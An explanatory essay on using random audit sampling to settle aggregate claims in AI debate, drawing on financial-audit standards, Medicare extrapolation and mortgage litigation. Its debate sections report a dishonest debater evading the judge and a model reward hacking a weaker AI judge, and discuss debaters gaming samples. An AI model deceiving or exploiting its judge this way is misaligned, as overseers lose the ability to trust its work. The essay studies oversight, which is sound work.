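# Statistical audit sampling as a way to settle disputed claims about overall quality in AI debate

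## What is a claim about overall quality, and why is it hard to judge in a debate?

Statistical audit sampling draws a conclusion about a large collection of items by inspecting a random selection of them, under rules the inspectors set beforehand. Financial auditors use it on accounts with far more entries than they could read. AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for a person to check. Two systems argue about the work, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which is right. Audit sampling becomes relevant to debate when the debaters disagree about a proportion, such as how much of a large computer program is faulty.

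Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), working at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. Both debaters see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then names the winner. Only one debater can win, so each benefits from exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the conjecture that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not hear every argument about every destination, but if both debaters are strong, each makes the most damaging reply available, so this one line of argument stands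 in for all the others.

A debate can therefore be much shorter than the thing it is about. When an answer is too long for the judge to read, the debaters reveal small parts of it. Irving and colleagues tested this on a small scale, using pictures of handwritten digits and an image classifier as the judge. Given six pixels picked at random, the classifier identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters took turns choosing the six pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the classifier was right 88.9% of the time.

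Debates in ordinary language have been harder to run. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues held trials at OpenAI in 2019 with people as debaters. They reported in *Writeup* that the dishonest side could often dodge a question and steer the judge away from the weak part of its case, so they moved to stricter formats in which each round narrows the dispute to one claim from the round before. They also found some arguments so large that an honest debater might know there was a flaw but be unable to find it.

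Recent results are better but uneven. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had AI debaters argue over little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while weaker AI judges showed no comparable gain in most settings. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used a weaker AI judge's verdicts to train a model to solve mathematics problems. Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's errors. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge remained reliable much longer, but only if the researchers capped the critic's word count; otherwise the critic won through length alone. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako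 and Goyal (2026) found gains on code and logic tasks in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. They acknowledge that five pairings are few. In all these experiments, the judge ruled on a single answer or statement that was either right or wrong.

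### Claims that one example can settle, and claims that it cannot

How much evidence a debater needs depends on the form of the claim. Suppose a codebase has 40,000 functions (named blocks of code that each do one job), and the judge can tell, with some effort, whether any given function is defective. The table gives the least evidence that would settle each of three claims beyond doubt.

| Claim about the 40,000 functions | Least evidence that proves it | Least evidence that refutes it |
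|---|---|---|
| There is a defect | 1 defective function | 40,000 sound functions |
| There is no defect | 40,000 sound functions | 1 defective function |
| At most 5% are defective | 38,000 sound functions | 2,001 defective functions |

Debate suits a dispute over whether the codebase has any defect at all very well, because one side can win by showing the judge one defective function. Irving and colleagues list it as a strength of debate that a debater needs to expose a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments. One function can't settle a claim that at most 5% of the functions are defective. This is an aggregate claim, a claim about how many units of a large artifact have some property. The artifact is the work in dispute, here the codebase, and the units are the pieces that the judge inspects and counts, here the functions.

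Suppose debater A defends the codebase and says that 2% of its functions (800) are defective, while debater B challenges it and says 8% (3,200). Before the debate, the judge sets the tolerable rate, which is the highest defect rate at which the claim still stands, at 5%. Each debater's figure is three percentage points from the tolerable rate, and this distance is called the margin.

If A is right, B can still show the judge up to 800 real defects, one after another, and a judge who has seen thirty bad functions in a row may well conclude that the code is bad overall. If B is right, A can still show 36,800 sound functions. Every example in either debate would be real, but the judge would be no closer to knowing the defect rate, because examples a debater picks show what exists and very little about how common it is. Rival debaters' choices served the judge better than random selection did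 with the handwritten digits, but random selection is the better guide to a proportion.

Aggregate claims also arise outside software. An editor might have to decide whether at most 5% of the scenes in a long novel contradict an earlier scene. A hospital moving to a new building might need to know whether at most 5% of the steps in its plan depend on something that no earlier step provides. In the social sciences, a claim may depend on the share of published papers that support it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain its debate rules. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that a system trained by debate would be safe to use inside an AI company. One premise of that argument is itself an aggregate claim, that the system makes mistakes in at most a set fraction of cases.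 The paper restricts the argument to settings where a few mistakes can do only a little damage.

Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that many judgments require combining several lines of evidence, while a debate follows only one. They had an answer for evidence that simply adds up, as a count does, and Barnes and colleagues give a small example. An honest debater says that there are 8 prime numbers up to 20, and a dishonest one says 9. The dishonest debater has to say where the 9 lie and claims that 5 of them are up to 10, where there are really 4. Asked where those 5 lie, it claims 2 between 5 and 10, where there is only 7. The judge can check an interval that short without help.

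The same halving would narrow the dispute between A and B from 40,000 functions to one in at most 16 steps. Irving and colleagues note that the method needs many rounds even for a simple average, a way of describing each subset that the judge can follow, and debaters who can work out the figure for every subset. Halving also tests an exact count, which is a problem when the claim is about a threshold. If A says 800 and the truth is 801, B can trace the discrepancy to one function and win, even though the codebase is far below the 5% threshold.

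### When a computer can check everything

The most direct way to settle a proportion is to inspect every unit, and there is no reason to sample when a computer can do the inspecting. A recent example comes from mathematics. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof written in its language, and it dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean code. Lean's users certified it as correct a day later.

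The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out the grounds for accepting the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof. Several checking programs accepted it, including some written by outside contributors and in different programming languages. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. No checker could confirm that Mathlib's statement really expresses the hypothesis, so the communities relied on experts in Lean and in number theory who had vetted the wording.

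Nobody proposed checking only a random thousand of the 17 million lines, because one invalid step would have invalidated the proof and a sample could easily have missed it. Complete checking was possible because Lean has an exact rule for what counts as a valid step, and a computer can apply that rule using very little compute.

In the codebase dispute, if "defective" means that a function fails to compile or fails an existing test, a computer can check all 40,000 functions and count the defective ones exactly. The judge is needed for defects that take understanding to recognise, such as a function whose behaviour differs subtly from its description. At 15 minutes each, judging 40,000 functions would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) points out that human time is typically among the most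 expensive resources in such a scheme, so the judge will look at a few hundred functions at most.

### What a random sample can promise

The population is the whole set of units that the claim is about, here all 40,000 functions. To sample from it, the judge needs a population list, a complete list of those units, which statisticians call the sampling frame. The judge numbers the entries from 1 to 40,000 and has a random number generator pick, say, 200 different numbers. The functions with those numbers form a random sample. Every function has the same chance of selection, whether or not it is defective and whether or not a debater wants the judge to see it, so the share of defective functions in the sample tends to be close to the share in the population.

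The sample's defect rate will seldom match the codebase's exactly, so the judge has to allow for luck. Suppose that 4 of the 200 sampled functions are defective, which is 2%. If the true rate were about 4.5%, only one random sample in twenty would contain 4 or fewer defective functions. That 4.5% is the 95% upper confidence limit, and since it is below the tolerable rate of 5%, the sample supports A. If B's figure of 8% were correct, fewer than one sample in 3,000 would contain so few. With 7 defective functions, the sample's rate would be only 3.5%, but the upper limit would be about 6.5%, so the judge could not accept the claim. The judge needs only an upper limit because having too few defects wouldn't count against the codebase.

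The "95%" describes the method over many uses. If judges computed such limits for a long series of codebases, each from a properly drawn sample, the true rate would be at or below the limit in at least 95% of cases. This does not mean that this particular codebase has a 95% chance of being below 4.5%. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists the equivalent reading of a confidence interval, a range with a limit at each end, among the common errors. The true rate is either inside the range or outside it. To attach a probability to one case, the judge would need a further assumption about which rates were plausible before sampling. If nearly every earlier codebase from the same source had a rate above 5%, a clean sample would more often be due to luck.

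The 95% guarantee also holds only if the other assumptions do. Greenland and colleagues stress that selection must be random, and they consider it even more crucial that nobody steered the analysis towards a desired result. If a judge draws three samples and reports only the one with the fewest errors, the 95% guarantee no longer holds.

Expertise does little to stop people misreading statistics. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies of how trained people interpret statistical results. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged whether six statements about a confidence interval were true. All six were false, but only about 2% of participants rejected them all, and more experienced people did no better. Other researchers have criticised that questionnaire, so the 2% deserves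 some caution, but the review's roughly dozen studies of confidence intervals consistently found that people had trouble interpreting them.

A judge in a debate can decide without interpreting the number. Lytsy and colleagues note that Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who introduced confidence intervals in 1934, regarded them as guides to action rather than statements of belief. Auditors likewise settle what result will count as acceptable before they look at any items. For the codebase, the rule could be to draw 200 functions and accept the claim if no more than 4 are defective. A codebase with more than 5% defective functions would pass that test less than 3% of the time. But if A is right and the rate is exactly 2%, the codebase will still fail more than a third of the time. A larger sample would reduce that risk.

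## How do financial auditors test a claim about a whole population?

Around 1900, many financial audits still covered every transaction, according to *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the AICPA, the main professional body of American accountants. Companies were growing too quickly for that to continue. For decades afterwards, auditors decided how many items to inspect largely by intuition. In a study published in 1955, several accountants planned the same hypothetical audit, and their views on sample sizes showed "no clear-cut pattern". Some auditors were trying statistical methods by then, and in 1962 a committee of the profession concluded that the auditing rules allowed them.

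The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of American public companies. Its standard on sampling, *AS 2315*, covers two kinds of test. In a test of controls, the auditor estimates the rate at which employees departed from a safeguard, such as a rule that a manager must approve every payment. Each departure is called a deviation. In a test of details, the auditor looks for misstatements, meaning wrong amounts in the accounts, and the result is a sum of money. Debaters A and B disagree about a rate, so the test of controls is the closer model for them.

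### From the objective to the conclusion

The auditor starts with the objective, because it determines the population. To learn whether managers approved payments, the auditor needs a full list of the year's payments and a definition of what counts as approval. The judge in the codebase debate would likewise define what makes a function defective and settle the list of 40,000 functions before anyone draws a sample.

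The auditor next sets the tolerable rate. Under the PCAOB standard, 5% or less is reasonable when the auditor wants strong assurance from the sample and plans no other test of the control, and 10% or more is reasonable when other evidence will support the conclusion. Two auditors could reasonably set different tolerable rates for the same control if one meant to rely on it more heavily.

The auditor then decides how much sampling risk to accept. Sampling risk is the chance that a properly drawn sample misrepresents the population, which can lead the auditor to trust a control that is too weak or distrust one that is sound. The standard mentions a risk of 5% to 10% for the first error. It gives no figure for the second, which it treats as a matter of efficiency because the auditor does some extra work and ordinarily still reaches the right conclusion. Unless a debate's rules provide for such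 extra work, A loses if the judge wrongly rejects the claim about the codebase.

The sample size depends on the tolerable rate, the acceptable risk and the rate of deviations the auditor expects to find. Population size has virtually no effect unless the population is very small, so a codebase ten times as large would need a sample of about the same size. The auditor must give every item in the population a chance to be picked, and can do this by using random numbers. For tests of details, the standard also accepts haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items by hand without following any deliberate pattern.

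The auditor applies the same procedure to each selected item and projects the result to the population. The sample's deviation rate is the best estimate of the population's rate, so it needs no adjustment, but the auditor has to scale up errors measured in dollars. If an auditor tests every twentieth item in a population of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000 in those 50 items, the projected overstatement is 20 times that, or $60,000.

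To reach a conclusion, the auditor compares the projection with the tolerable misstatement, the monetary counterpart of the tolerable rate. In another of the standard's examples, a $1 million account has a tolerable misstatement of $50,000. A projection of $10,000 leaves enough margin for an unrepresentative sample, but if the projection is just under $50,000, the true figure could easily be over the limit. The auditor also considers what caused each error, and ordinarily investigates more broadly if the evidence points to fraud rather than carelessness.

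### What 60 clean items are worth

The standard illustrates the last step with a sample of 60 items and a tolerable deviation rate of 5%. The risk that the true rate exceeds 5% is acceptably low if the auditor finds no deviations, but may be unacceptably high if the auditor finds two or more.

The PCAOB gives no probabilities for this example, but they can be calculated. If exactly 5% of the items are deviations, the chance of drawing 60 sound items in a row is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The chance of drawing exactly one deviation is 60 × 0.05 × 0.95^59, or about 14.5%, so a rule that allowed one deviation would pass this population about 19% of the time. The example doesn't specify what an auditor should do about a single deviation, but 19% is well above the 5% to 10% given elsewhere in the standard.

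The next table applies both rules to the codebase.

| True share of defective functions | Chance of passing if the rule allows no defects in 60 | Chance of passing if the rule allows one defect in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (A's figure) | 30% | 66% |
| 5% (the tolerable rate) | 4.6% | 19% |
| 8% (B's figure) | 0.7% | 4.2% |

Under the stricter rule, a codebase as bad as B says would almost never pass. But if A is right, the codebase would still fail 70% of the time. It would have a 95% chance of passing only if it contained about 34 or fewer defective functions. Auditors can accept such a strict test because they use it on controls they expect to work almost always, and because a failure only leads to more testing, but a judge whose verdict is final needs a larger sample.

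Auditors also seldom depend on a sample alone. An appendix to the standard gives a formula for the risk that a test of details may carry:

TD = AR / (IR × CR × AP)

AR is the overall risk the auditor is willing to take of missing a misstatement larger than the tolerable amount. IR is the inherent risk, or how prone the account is to such a misstatement without any safeguards. CR is the chance that the company's controls fail to catch it, and AP is the chance that the auditor's other procedures miss it too. TD is the allowable risk that the sample leads the auditor to accept an account with such a misstatement. Suppose AR is 5%, IR is at its maximum of 1, CR is 50% and AP is 30%. TD is then 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33%. The auditor can use a sample with a one-in-three chance of missing such a misstatement, because other checks would usually have caught it.

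A judge with no other evidence would have to set IR, CR and AP to 1, so the sample alone would have to meet the 5% limit. The small samples common in audits are therefore a poor precedent for debate.

The formula also treats nonsampling risk as negligible. This is the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for any reason other than which items happened to be sampled. An auditor may fail to notice that a document is false, or may choose a procedure that cannot reveal the problem. Inspecting every item would not help in either case. According to paragraph .11 of the standard, good planning, supervision and conduct can make this risk negligible, but that is a lot to assume when the judge is weaker than the debaters.

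An amended paragraph .11 takes effect on December 15, 2026, but it doesn't change how auditors sample. The PCAOB (2024) deleted a cross-reference to an older standard that it is withdrawing, and shortened "a firm's audit practice" to "a firm's audit". The amendment is part of a package built around QC 1000, a new standard on quality control inside audit firms, which the PCAOB (2025) postponed by a year. Prickett (2026), in *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation*, confirmed in November that the December date still held.

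### Items that are unavailable, important or missing from the list

Sometimes an auditor can't inspect a selected item, perhaps because the paperwork has disappeared. If auditors dropped such items, a company could improve its result by losing the paperwork for its worst transactions. In a test of controls, the auditor therefore ordinarily counts the item as a deviation. In a test of details, the PCAOB standard lets the auditor leave the item unexamined if counting it as misstated would not change the conclusion. If it would, the auditor looks for other evidence. The auditor also considers whether the reason the item couldn't be inspected casts doubt on management's honesty.

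The international standard on sampling, ISA 530, has a firmer rule. In the version published by Australia's auditing standards board (AUASB), if the auditor cannot carry out the planned procedure or a suitable alternative on a selected item, the auditor must count that item as a deviation or a misstatement. The auditor may draw a replacement only when the procedure does not apply to the selected item.

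In the codebase debate, if the judge needed a function's written description to tell whether it was defective and A couldn't produce one, the function would count as defective. If the entry was a comment mistakenly listed as a function, the judge would draw another. Counting functions that can't be assessed as defective removes A's incentive to hide evidence, but it gives B a reason to argue that a sound function is impossible to assess. The debaters would have to agree beforehand on when a function counts as impossible to assess.

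Under the standard, the auditor examines every item for which no sampling risk is acceptable, such as one that could by itself contain a misstatement as large as the tolerable amount. The auditor then samples only from the rest. The AICPA guide describes a company that has bought $2 million of equipment and buildings. Five purchases account for $1.6 million and 400 smaller ones for $400,000. The auditor might examine all five large purchases and then consider whether to sample the others. That decision depends on the risk in the $400,000, not on the fact that the auditor has already covered 80% of the money. A judge could likewise inspect every function that handles passwords or payments, sample the others, and add any defects found in the critical functions to the total projected from the sample.

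Sampling a list cannot reveal items missing from it, so an auditor who worries that a company has left some debts out of its accounts cannot find them by sampling the recorded debts. The standard recommends starting from a source that would include the missing items. For example, payments made after the end of the year may reveal purchases that the company should have recorded earlier. In software, the equivalent omission is a required feature that nobody wrote. The judge would look for these by sampling requirements from the specification and checking whether the code meets each one. This would test a different claim from the one about defective functions, with its own population and tolerable rate.

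### Sampling in proportion to money

When the claim is about money, auditors can use monetary-unit sampling, in which they draw individual dollars at random and inspect the items that contain them. If they gave every invoice the same chance of selection, they might spend most of their time on trivial amounts.

Suppose an account has five invoices that total $50,000. The auditor numbers the dollars from 1 to 50,000 and selects every 10,000th dollar, starting at a random number between 1 and 10,000, in this case 7,000.

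| Invoice | Recorded amount | Position in the line | Selected dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,000 | 1 to 4,000 | None |
| 2 | $30,000 | 4,001 to 34,000 | 7,000, 17,000 and 27,000 |
| 3 | $1,000 | 34,001 to 35,000 | None |
| 4 | $9,000 | 35,001 to 44,000 | 37,000 |
| 5 | $6,000 | 44,001 to 50,000 | 47,000 |

The auditor inspects invoices 2, 4 and 5, which contain $45,000 of the $50,000. Invoice 2 was certain to be selected because it is larger than the $10,000 gap between selected dollars, while invoice 3 had only a 10% chance. Suppose invoice 4 should have been $7,200, which means the company overstated it by 20%. The selected dollar in that invoice represents $10,000, so the projected overstatement is 20% of $10,000, or $2,000. In practice the auditor would select many more dollars and add an allowance for sampling risk.

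The method works best for finding amounts that were recorded too high. If the company had recorded a $30,000 invoice as $300, the invoice would have had only a 3% chance of being selected.

A judge could sample a codebase in the same way by numbering its lines. A 300-line function would then be 30 times as likely to be picked as a 10-line one. The sample would estimate the share of code that lies in defective functions, which could differ greatly from the share of functions that are defective. A's 2% and B's 8% are shares of functions, so in their debate every function should have the same chance of being picked.

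### How large firms apply the rules

The standards leave much to judgment, and firms differ in how they sample. For *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (2015), Christensen, Elder and Glover put open-ended questions to the sampling experts at the national offices of six international firms, including the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). For tests of controls, three firms used statistical sampling and three did not. The firms' typical planning figures implied samples of 22 to 59 items. A tolerable deviation rate of 10% at 90% confidence requires 22 items, and a rate of 5% at 95% confidence requires 59. Both sample sizes assume that the auditor will find no deviations, as the firms normally did when planning.

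For tests of details, four of the six firms favoured statistical methods, and monetary-unit sampling was the most common. Confidence levels ranged from 30% to 96%, depending partly on how much assurance came from other work. Most samples had between 10 and 100 items. All six firms allowed haphazard selection in these tests, but three required a larger sample when auditors used it. A larger sample does little to correct selection bias, because an auditor who unconsciously avoids bulky files will keep avoiding them as the sample grows.

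The firms also differed on how to respond to a deviation in a test of controls. Two said their teams could double the sample and accept the control if they found no more deviations. An expert at another firm said its teams usually didn't, because they would probably find more. Doubling the sample only slightly raises the risk of accepting a bad population if the auditor sets the rule in advance. Suppose a judge accepts the codebase after 60 clean functions, or after one defect in the first 60 and none in a further 60. A codebase with 5% defective functions would pass 5.3% of the time, compared with 4.6% if the judge accepted only a clean first sample. For a codebase with 2% defective functions, the chance of passing would rise from 30% to 41%. If the judge instead kept drawing new samples until one came out clean, the risk of accepting a bad codebase would no longer be limited in this way.

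The survey describes head-office policy, which may differ from what audit teams do, and is more than ten years old. In 2023, the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), published a newer study, *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*. It compared the methods of seven large firms and looked at working papers from eight inspections. It again found substantial variation, although most firms had based their methods on the same American guide. Firms generally required 90% to 95% confidence from all their evidence combined for the most serious risks, and 33% to 50% for low risks.

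The working papers showed that some teams had cut their samples because of assurance from other procedures, usually without explaining where that assurance came from. In some cases the sample was then too small to support a conclusion. In a debate, A could likewise cite the codebase's test results or its developers' good record to argue for inspecting fewer functions. The judge could guard against this by fixing the sample size before hearing either side. ICAS, the professional body for Scottish accountants, also regularly finds smaller firms capping their samples at a fixed maximum whatever the risk, according to its *FRC’s thematic review of audit sampling*.

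The FRC review also wrongly explains 95% confidence as a 95% probability that the account has no material misstatement. Greenland and colleagues listed much the same misreading among the common errors.

### Errors explained away as anomalies

Auditors have particular trouble projecting the errors they find to the population. A team may instead call an error an anomaly, meaning a one-off that is not representative of the population. One firm in the survey by Christensen and colleagues banned this. At another, teams did so in fewer than half of their samples in tests of details, and did not need permission. One expert said that teams sometimes ignored an error because it was small, without realising how large it could become when projected.

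ISA 530 lets an auditor treat an error found in a sample as an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances". The AUASB text requires the auditor to do additional work and become highly certain that the error does not affect the rest of the population.

Strictness is justified because almost any error looks unique when described in enough detail, for example as an invoice that a new employee entered on the day the system failed. But if a codebase contained only one defect of some kind, a random sample of 200 of its 40,000 functions would have only a 1 in 200 chance of including it. When such a defect turns up, it is more likely that there are others like it, or that the codebase has many different "unique" defects.

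The exception could easily decide the debate between A and B. Under the rule from the previous section, the judge accepts the claim if a sample of 200 contains no more than 4 defective functions. If the sample contains 7, the claim fails, but A could win by explaining away only three of them, and a capable debater could probably find a plausible story for each. The judge can prevent this by counting every defective function in the sample, whatever the cause, because the claim is about how many functions have defects, including unusual ones.

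### Inspection findings and software that tests every item

American inspectors still find faults in sampling, though their published figures seldom separate these from other faults. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) lists audit sampling among the deficiencies in auditors' work on revenue. It also shows how much the choice of sample matters, because the inspectors pick some audits at random and others because they look risky. For the 2024 inspections, they expected 19% of the randomly chosen audits and 37% of the risky ones to appear in Part I.A of their reports, which covers the most significant deficiencies. Only the rate for the randomly chosen audits can indicate how common such deficiencies are across all audits.

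*Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) reports that the share of the Big Four's inspected audits with Part I.A deficiencies fell from 26% in the 2023 inspections to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. With 64 audits inspected at each firm, the fall is very unlikely to be luck. The audits may have improved, or the inspectors may have become more lenient or picked easier cases, and we can't tell which from the percentages.

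Software now allows auditors to test some populations in full. PCAOB amendments clarify auditors' duties when they analyse data with such tools (Federal Register, 2024). In August 2026 the IAASB, which issues the international auditing standards, proposed revising three of them, partly to keep up with new technology, but ISA 530, the sampling standard, was not among them (IAASB, 2026). The FRC found in 2023 that sampling was still widespread at large firms despite the new tools.

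Testing every item removes sampling risk but leaves nonsampling risk. A program can match every recorded sale to a shipping record and list the mismatches, but it won't list a fake sale if someone has also invented a matching shipping record. Auditors can also misuse the output. PCAOB inspectors found audit teams that had used software to analyse how revenue moved with other figures without properly evaluating the data. Some teams noticed entries unrelated to revenue but did not consider how those entries affected their test.

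Auditors can combine the two approaches by running software over the whole population and sampling to find errors the software can't detect. For the codebase, the judge would sample only from the functions that had passed the existing tests. The overall defect rate would then combine the exact number of functions that failed with an estimate of how many of the others are defective.

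## What happens when the audited party fights the sample?

Financial auditors and their clients seldom go to court over a sample, but the arguments are much fiercer when a sample decides how much money someone must repay. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people 65 or over and some younger disabled people, pays far more claims than it can check, so its contractors review a sample of a doctor's or hospital's claims and may use the result to demand repayment for the whole set. The provider can respond with its own experts and appeal through several levels, up to a federal court. Debaters A and B are in a similar position because they have opposite interests in a single proportion and need someone else to decide it.

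### How Medicare turns a sample into a demand

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, uses the term "extrapolation" for projecting a sample's results onto the whole population. Under a 2003 law, a contractor can extrapolate only after finding a sustained or high level of payment error, or documenting that the provider kept making errors after someone explained the rules. The provider can't appeal a finding that the level of error is high. CMS's *Guidance Regarding the Use of Statistical Sampling for Overpayment Estimation* (2019) gave an error rate of 50% or more in an earlier review as one example of a high level. CMS's *Updates of Chapters 4 and 8 in Publication (Pub.) 100-08* (2023) replaced that figure with a comparison to similar providers.

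The contractor chooses a period, lists the provider's paid claims and draws a random sample under a plan that a qualified statistician has approved. Reviewers work out what Medicare should have paid for each sampled claim, with help from doctors where the answer depends on medical judgement. Underpayments count as negative overpayments, so they reduce the total overpayment. A claim also counts as an overpayment if the provider doesn't supply its records.

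Suppose a clinic has 10,000 paid claims, and a random sample of 100 shows an average overpayment of $40 with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the claims vary) of $100. The midpoint, or best single estimate, is 10,000 × $40, or $400,000. In most cases, though, the contractor should demand only the lower limit of a one-sided 90% confidence interval:

10,000 × ($40 − 1.29 × $9.95) ≈ $272,000

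The $9.95 is the standard error, which measures how far the average of such a sample typically falls from the true average. The 1.29 is the multiplier for a one-sided 90% limit with a sample of 100. In about 90% of audits, a demand set this way should be no higher than the true overpayment, although CMS concedes that the standard formulas may not reach 90% in every situation.

CMS says that asking for less than the midpoint gives the provider the benefit of the uncertainty and lets the contractor recover a reasonable sum without the larger sample it might need to defend the midpoint. A sample of 400 with the same average and spread would raise the clinic's bill to about $337,000, so the government recovers less when the sample is small. The contractor may still demand the midpoint if the estimate is very precise and there are sound statistical reasons for doing so.

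Which confidence limit the judge uses depends on which debater has the burden of proof. In the codebase debate, A had to prove the claim, so the judge used an upper limit, and A lost with 7 defective functions in a sample of 200. If B had to prove that more than 5% were defective, the judge would use a lower limit. With the same sample, that limit would be about 2% at 90% confidence, so B would lose. B would need at least 15 defective functions to win. With 5 to 14, neither debater could prove their side, so the rules must set in advance who loses when the sample is inconclusive.

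### The fight over Medicare Advantage

Much larger sums are at stake in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover Medicare patients. The government pays an insurer more for sicker members, and risk adjustment data validation (RADV) audits check whether medical records support the diagnoses the insurer reports. The health department's inspector general runs separate audits. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reported that two of the inspector general's audits found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years. Insurers have contested such findings for years. MMIT's *Humana Disputes OIG’s Audit, Questions Use of Sampling* describes an earlier finding of nearly $200 million on a contract with some 485,000 members, which Humana vigorously disputed.

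CMS (2023) issued a rule under which it would extrapolate from RADV audits, using any statistically valid method that suited the audit. Groom's *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results* (2025) gives the example of a $1 billion contract in which 5% of the sampled diagnoses lack support. If CMS applied that rate to the whole contract, it would recover $50 million. CMS expected the rule to bring in $4.7 billion, according to Becker's *Judge sides with Humana, tosses Medicare Advantage audit rule*.

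Humana sued, mainly over an adjustment to the result and not over how CMS drew its samples. CMS calculates the extra payment for each diagnosis from traditional Medicare data, where some diagnoses also lack support in the medical records. Some patients with unsupported diagnoses don't have the disease, which lowers the average cost of treating people listed as having it. Insurers argue that CMS would underpay them if it set payments from imperfect records and then held insurers to perfect ones. They wanted CMS to keep a "fee-for-service adjuster", an allowance for the errors in traditional Medicare.

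In 2018, CMS had proposed dropping the adjuster based on its own study. WilmerHale's *Decision Vacating CMS Rule Governing RADV Audits Has Important Implications for Medicare* (2025), which is sympathetic to the insurers, reports that the insurers obtained the data and submitted analyses of the study's flaws. In the final rule, CMS no longer relied on the study and instead argued that the law didn't require this kind of equivalence in audits.

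On September 25, 2025, a federal court in Texas struck down the rule. According to Crowell & Moring's *Court Vacates CMS's 2023 Final Rule on RADV Audits* (2025), the judge found that CMS's new reasoning was not a "logical outgrowth" of its 2018 proposal, so the public had not had a proper chance to comment on it. Milliman (2025), an actuarial firm, noted that the ruling was procedural and didn't address the substance of the rule. The ruling is therefore poor evidence that extrapolation is unreliable. The government appealed, and the Fifth Circuit scheduled oral argument for October 5, 2026 (*Humana v. Kennedy* scheduling order, 2026). On October 22, Analysis Group (2026), a consultancy, described the litigation as ongoing.

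CMS has continued to audit in the meantime. In March 2026 CMS (2026) notified insurers whose contracts it had selected for audits of their 2020 payments. In August it issued its *Payment Year 2024 Medicare Advantage Contract-Specific RADV Audit Methods and Instructions* (2026). Under these instructions, each contract's population list includes only members whom at least one of two prediction models places in the top quarter for expected error. CMS samples 200 members from each of the ten longest lists and 100, 50 or 35 from each of the others, depending on the list's length. It can extrapolate only to the members on the list, not to the whole contract.

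The August instructions also treat uncertainty differently from the manual for ordinary claims. If the lower limit of the 90% interval is above zero, CMS sets the extrapolated overpayment at the interval's midpoint. If the limit is zero or below, CMS collects only the errors in the sample. For a list 100 times as long as the sample, a tiny change in the results that moves the limit across zero could change the bill roughly a hundredfold. For now, CMS plans to collect only the overpayments for sampled members, but it reserves the right to collect the extrapolated amounts later if the law allows.

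### Mortgages on trial: FHFA v. Nomura

The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) made a sample central to one of the largest disputes to follow the 2008 financial crisis. The agency controls Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies that had bought securities backed by pools of home loans. It sued on their behalf, claiming that the banks that sold the securities had misdescribed the loans. Its fifteen related lawsuits covered 449 securitizations and roughly 1.1 million loans, according to the law firm Orrick.

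The FHFA planned to "re-underwrite" a sample of the 1.1 million loan files and extrapolate the results to the pools. Re-underwriting means checking a loan again against the rules the lender was supposed to follow. The banks jointly asked the court to exclude the results, arguing that the method of choosing the sample was flawed. Judge Denise Cote refused in December 2012. Most of the banks later settled, but Nomura and RBS went to trial over seven securitizations from 2005 to 2007.

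The FHFA's statistician, Charles Cowan, drew about 100 loans at random from each group of loans backing the securities. Another expert, Robert Hunter, re-underwrote them, and the defence disputed his findings. Nomura also asked Cote to exclude Hunter's testimony about errors in the spreadsheets that had described the loans before the deals closed, and the FHFA asked her to exclude evidence about the automated systems that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac used to assess loans.

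In a pretrial memorandum, Nomura and RBS (2015) first argued that for five of the seven securities there was no evidence of a misleading statement about lending criteria. They then argued that even if the documents had promised that the loans generally followed the lenders' guidelines, the evidence did not show that this was false. They said the same about a stricter reading, under which the documents promised general compliance with every criterion in every guideline. They attacked Cowan's extrapolations only after making those arguments. The defendants were disputing what counted as a defect as well as how many there were. A could do the same with the codebase by arguing that "defective" should mean only functions that fail in normal use.

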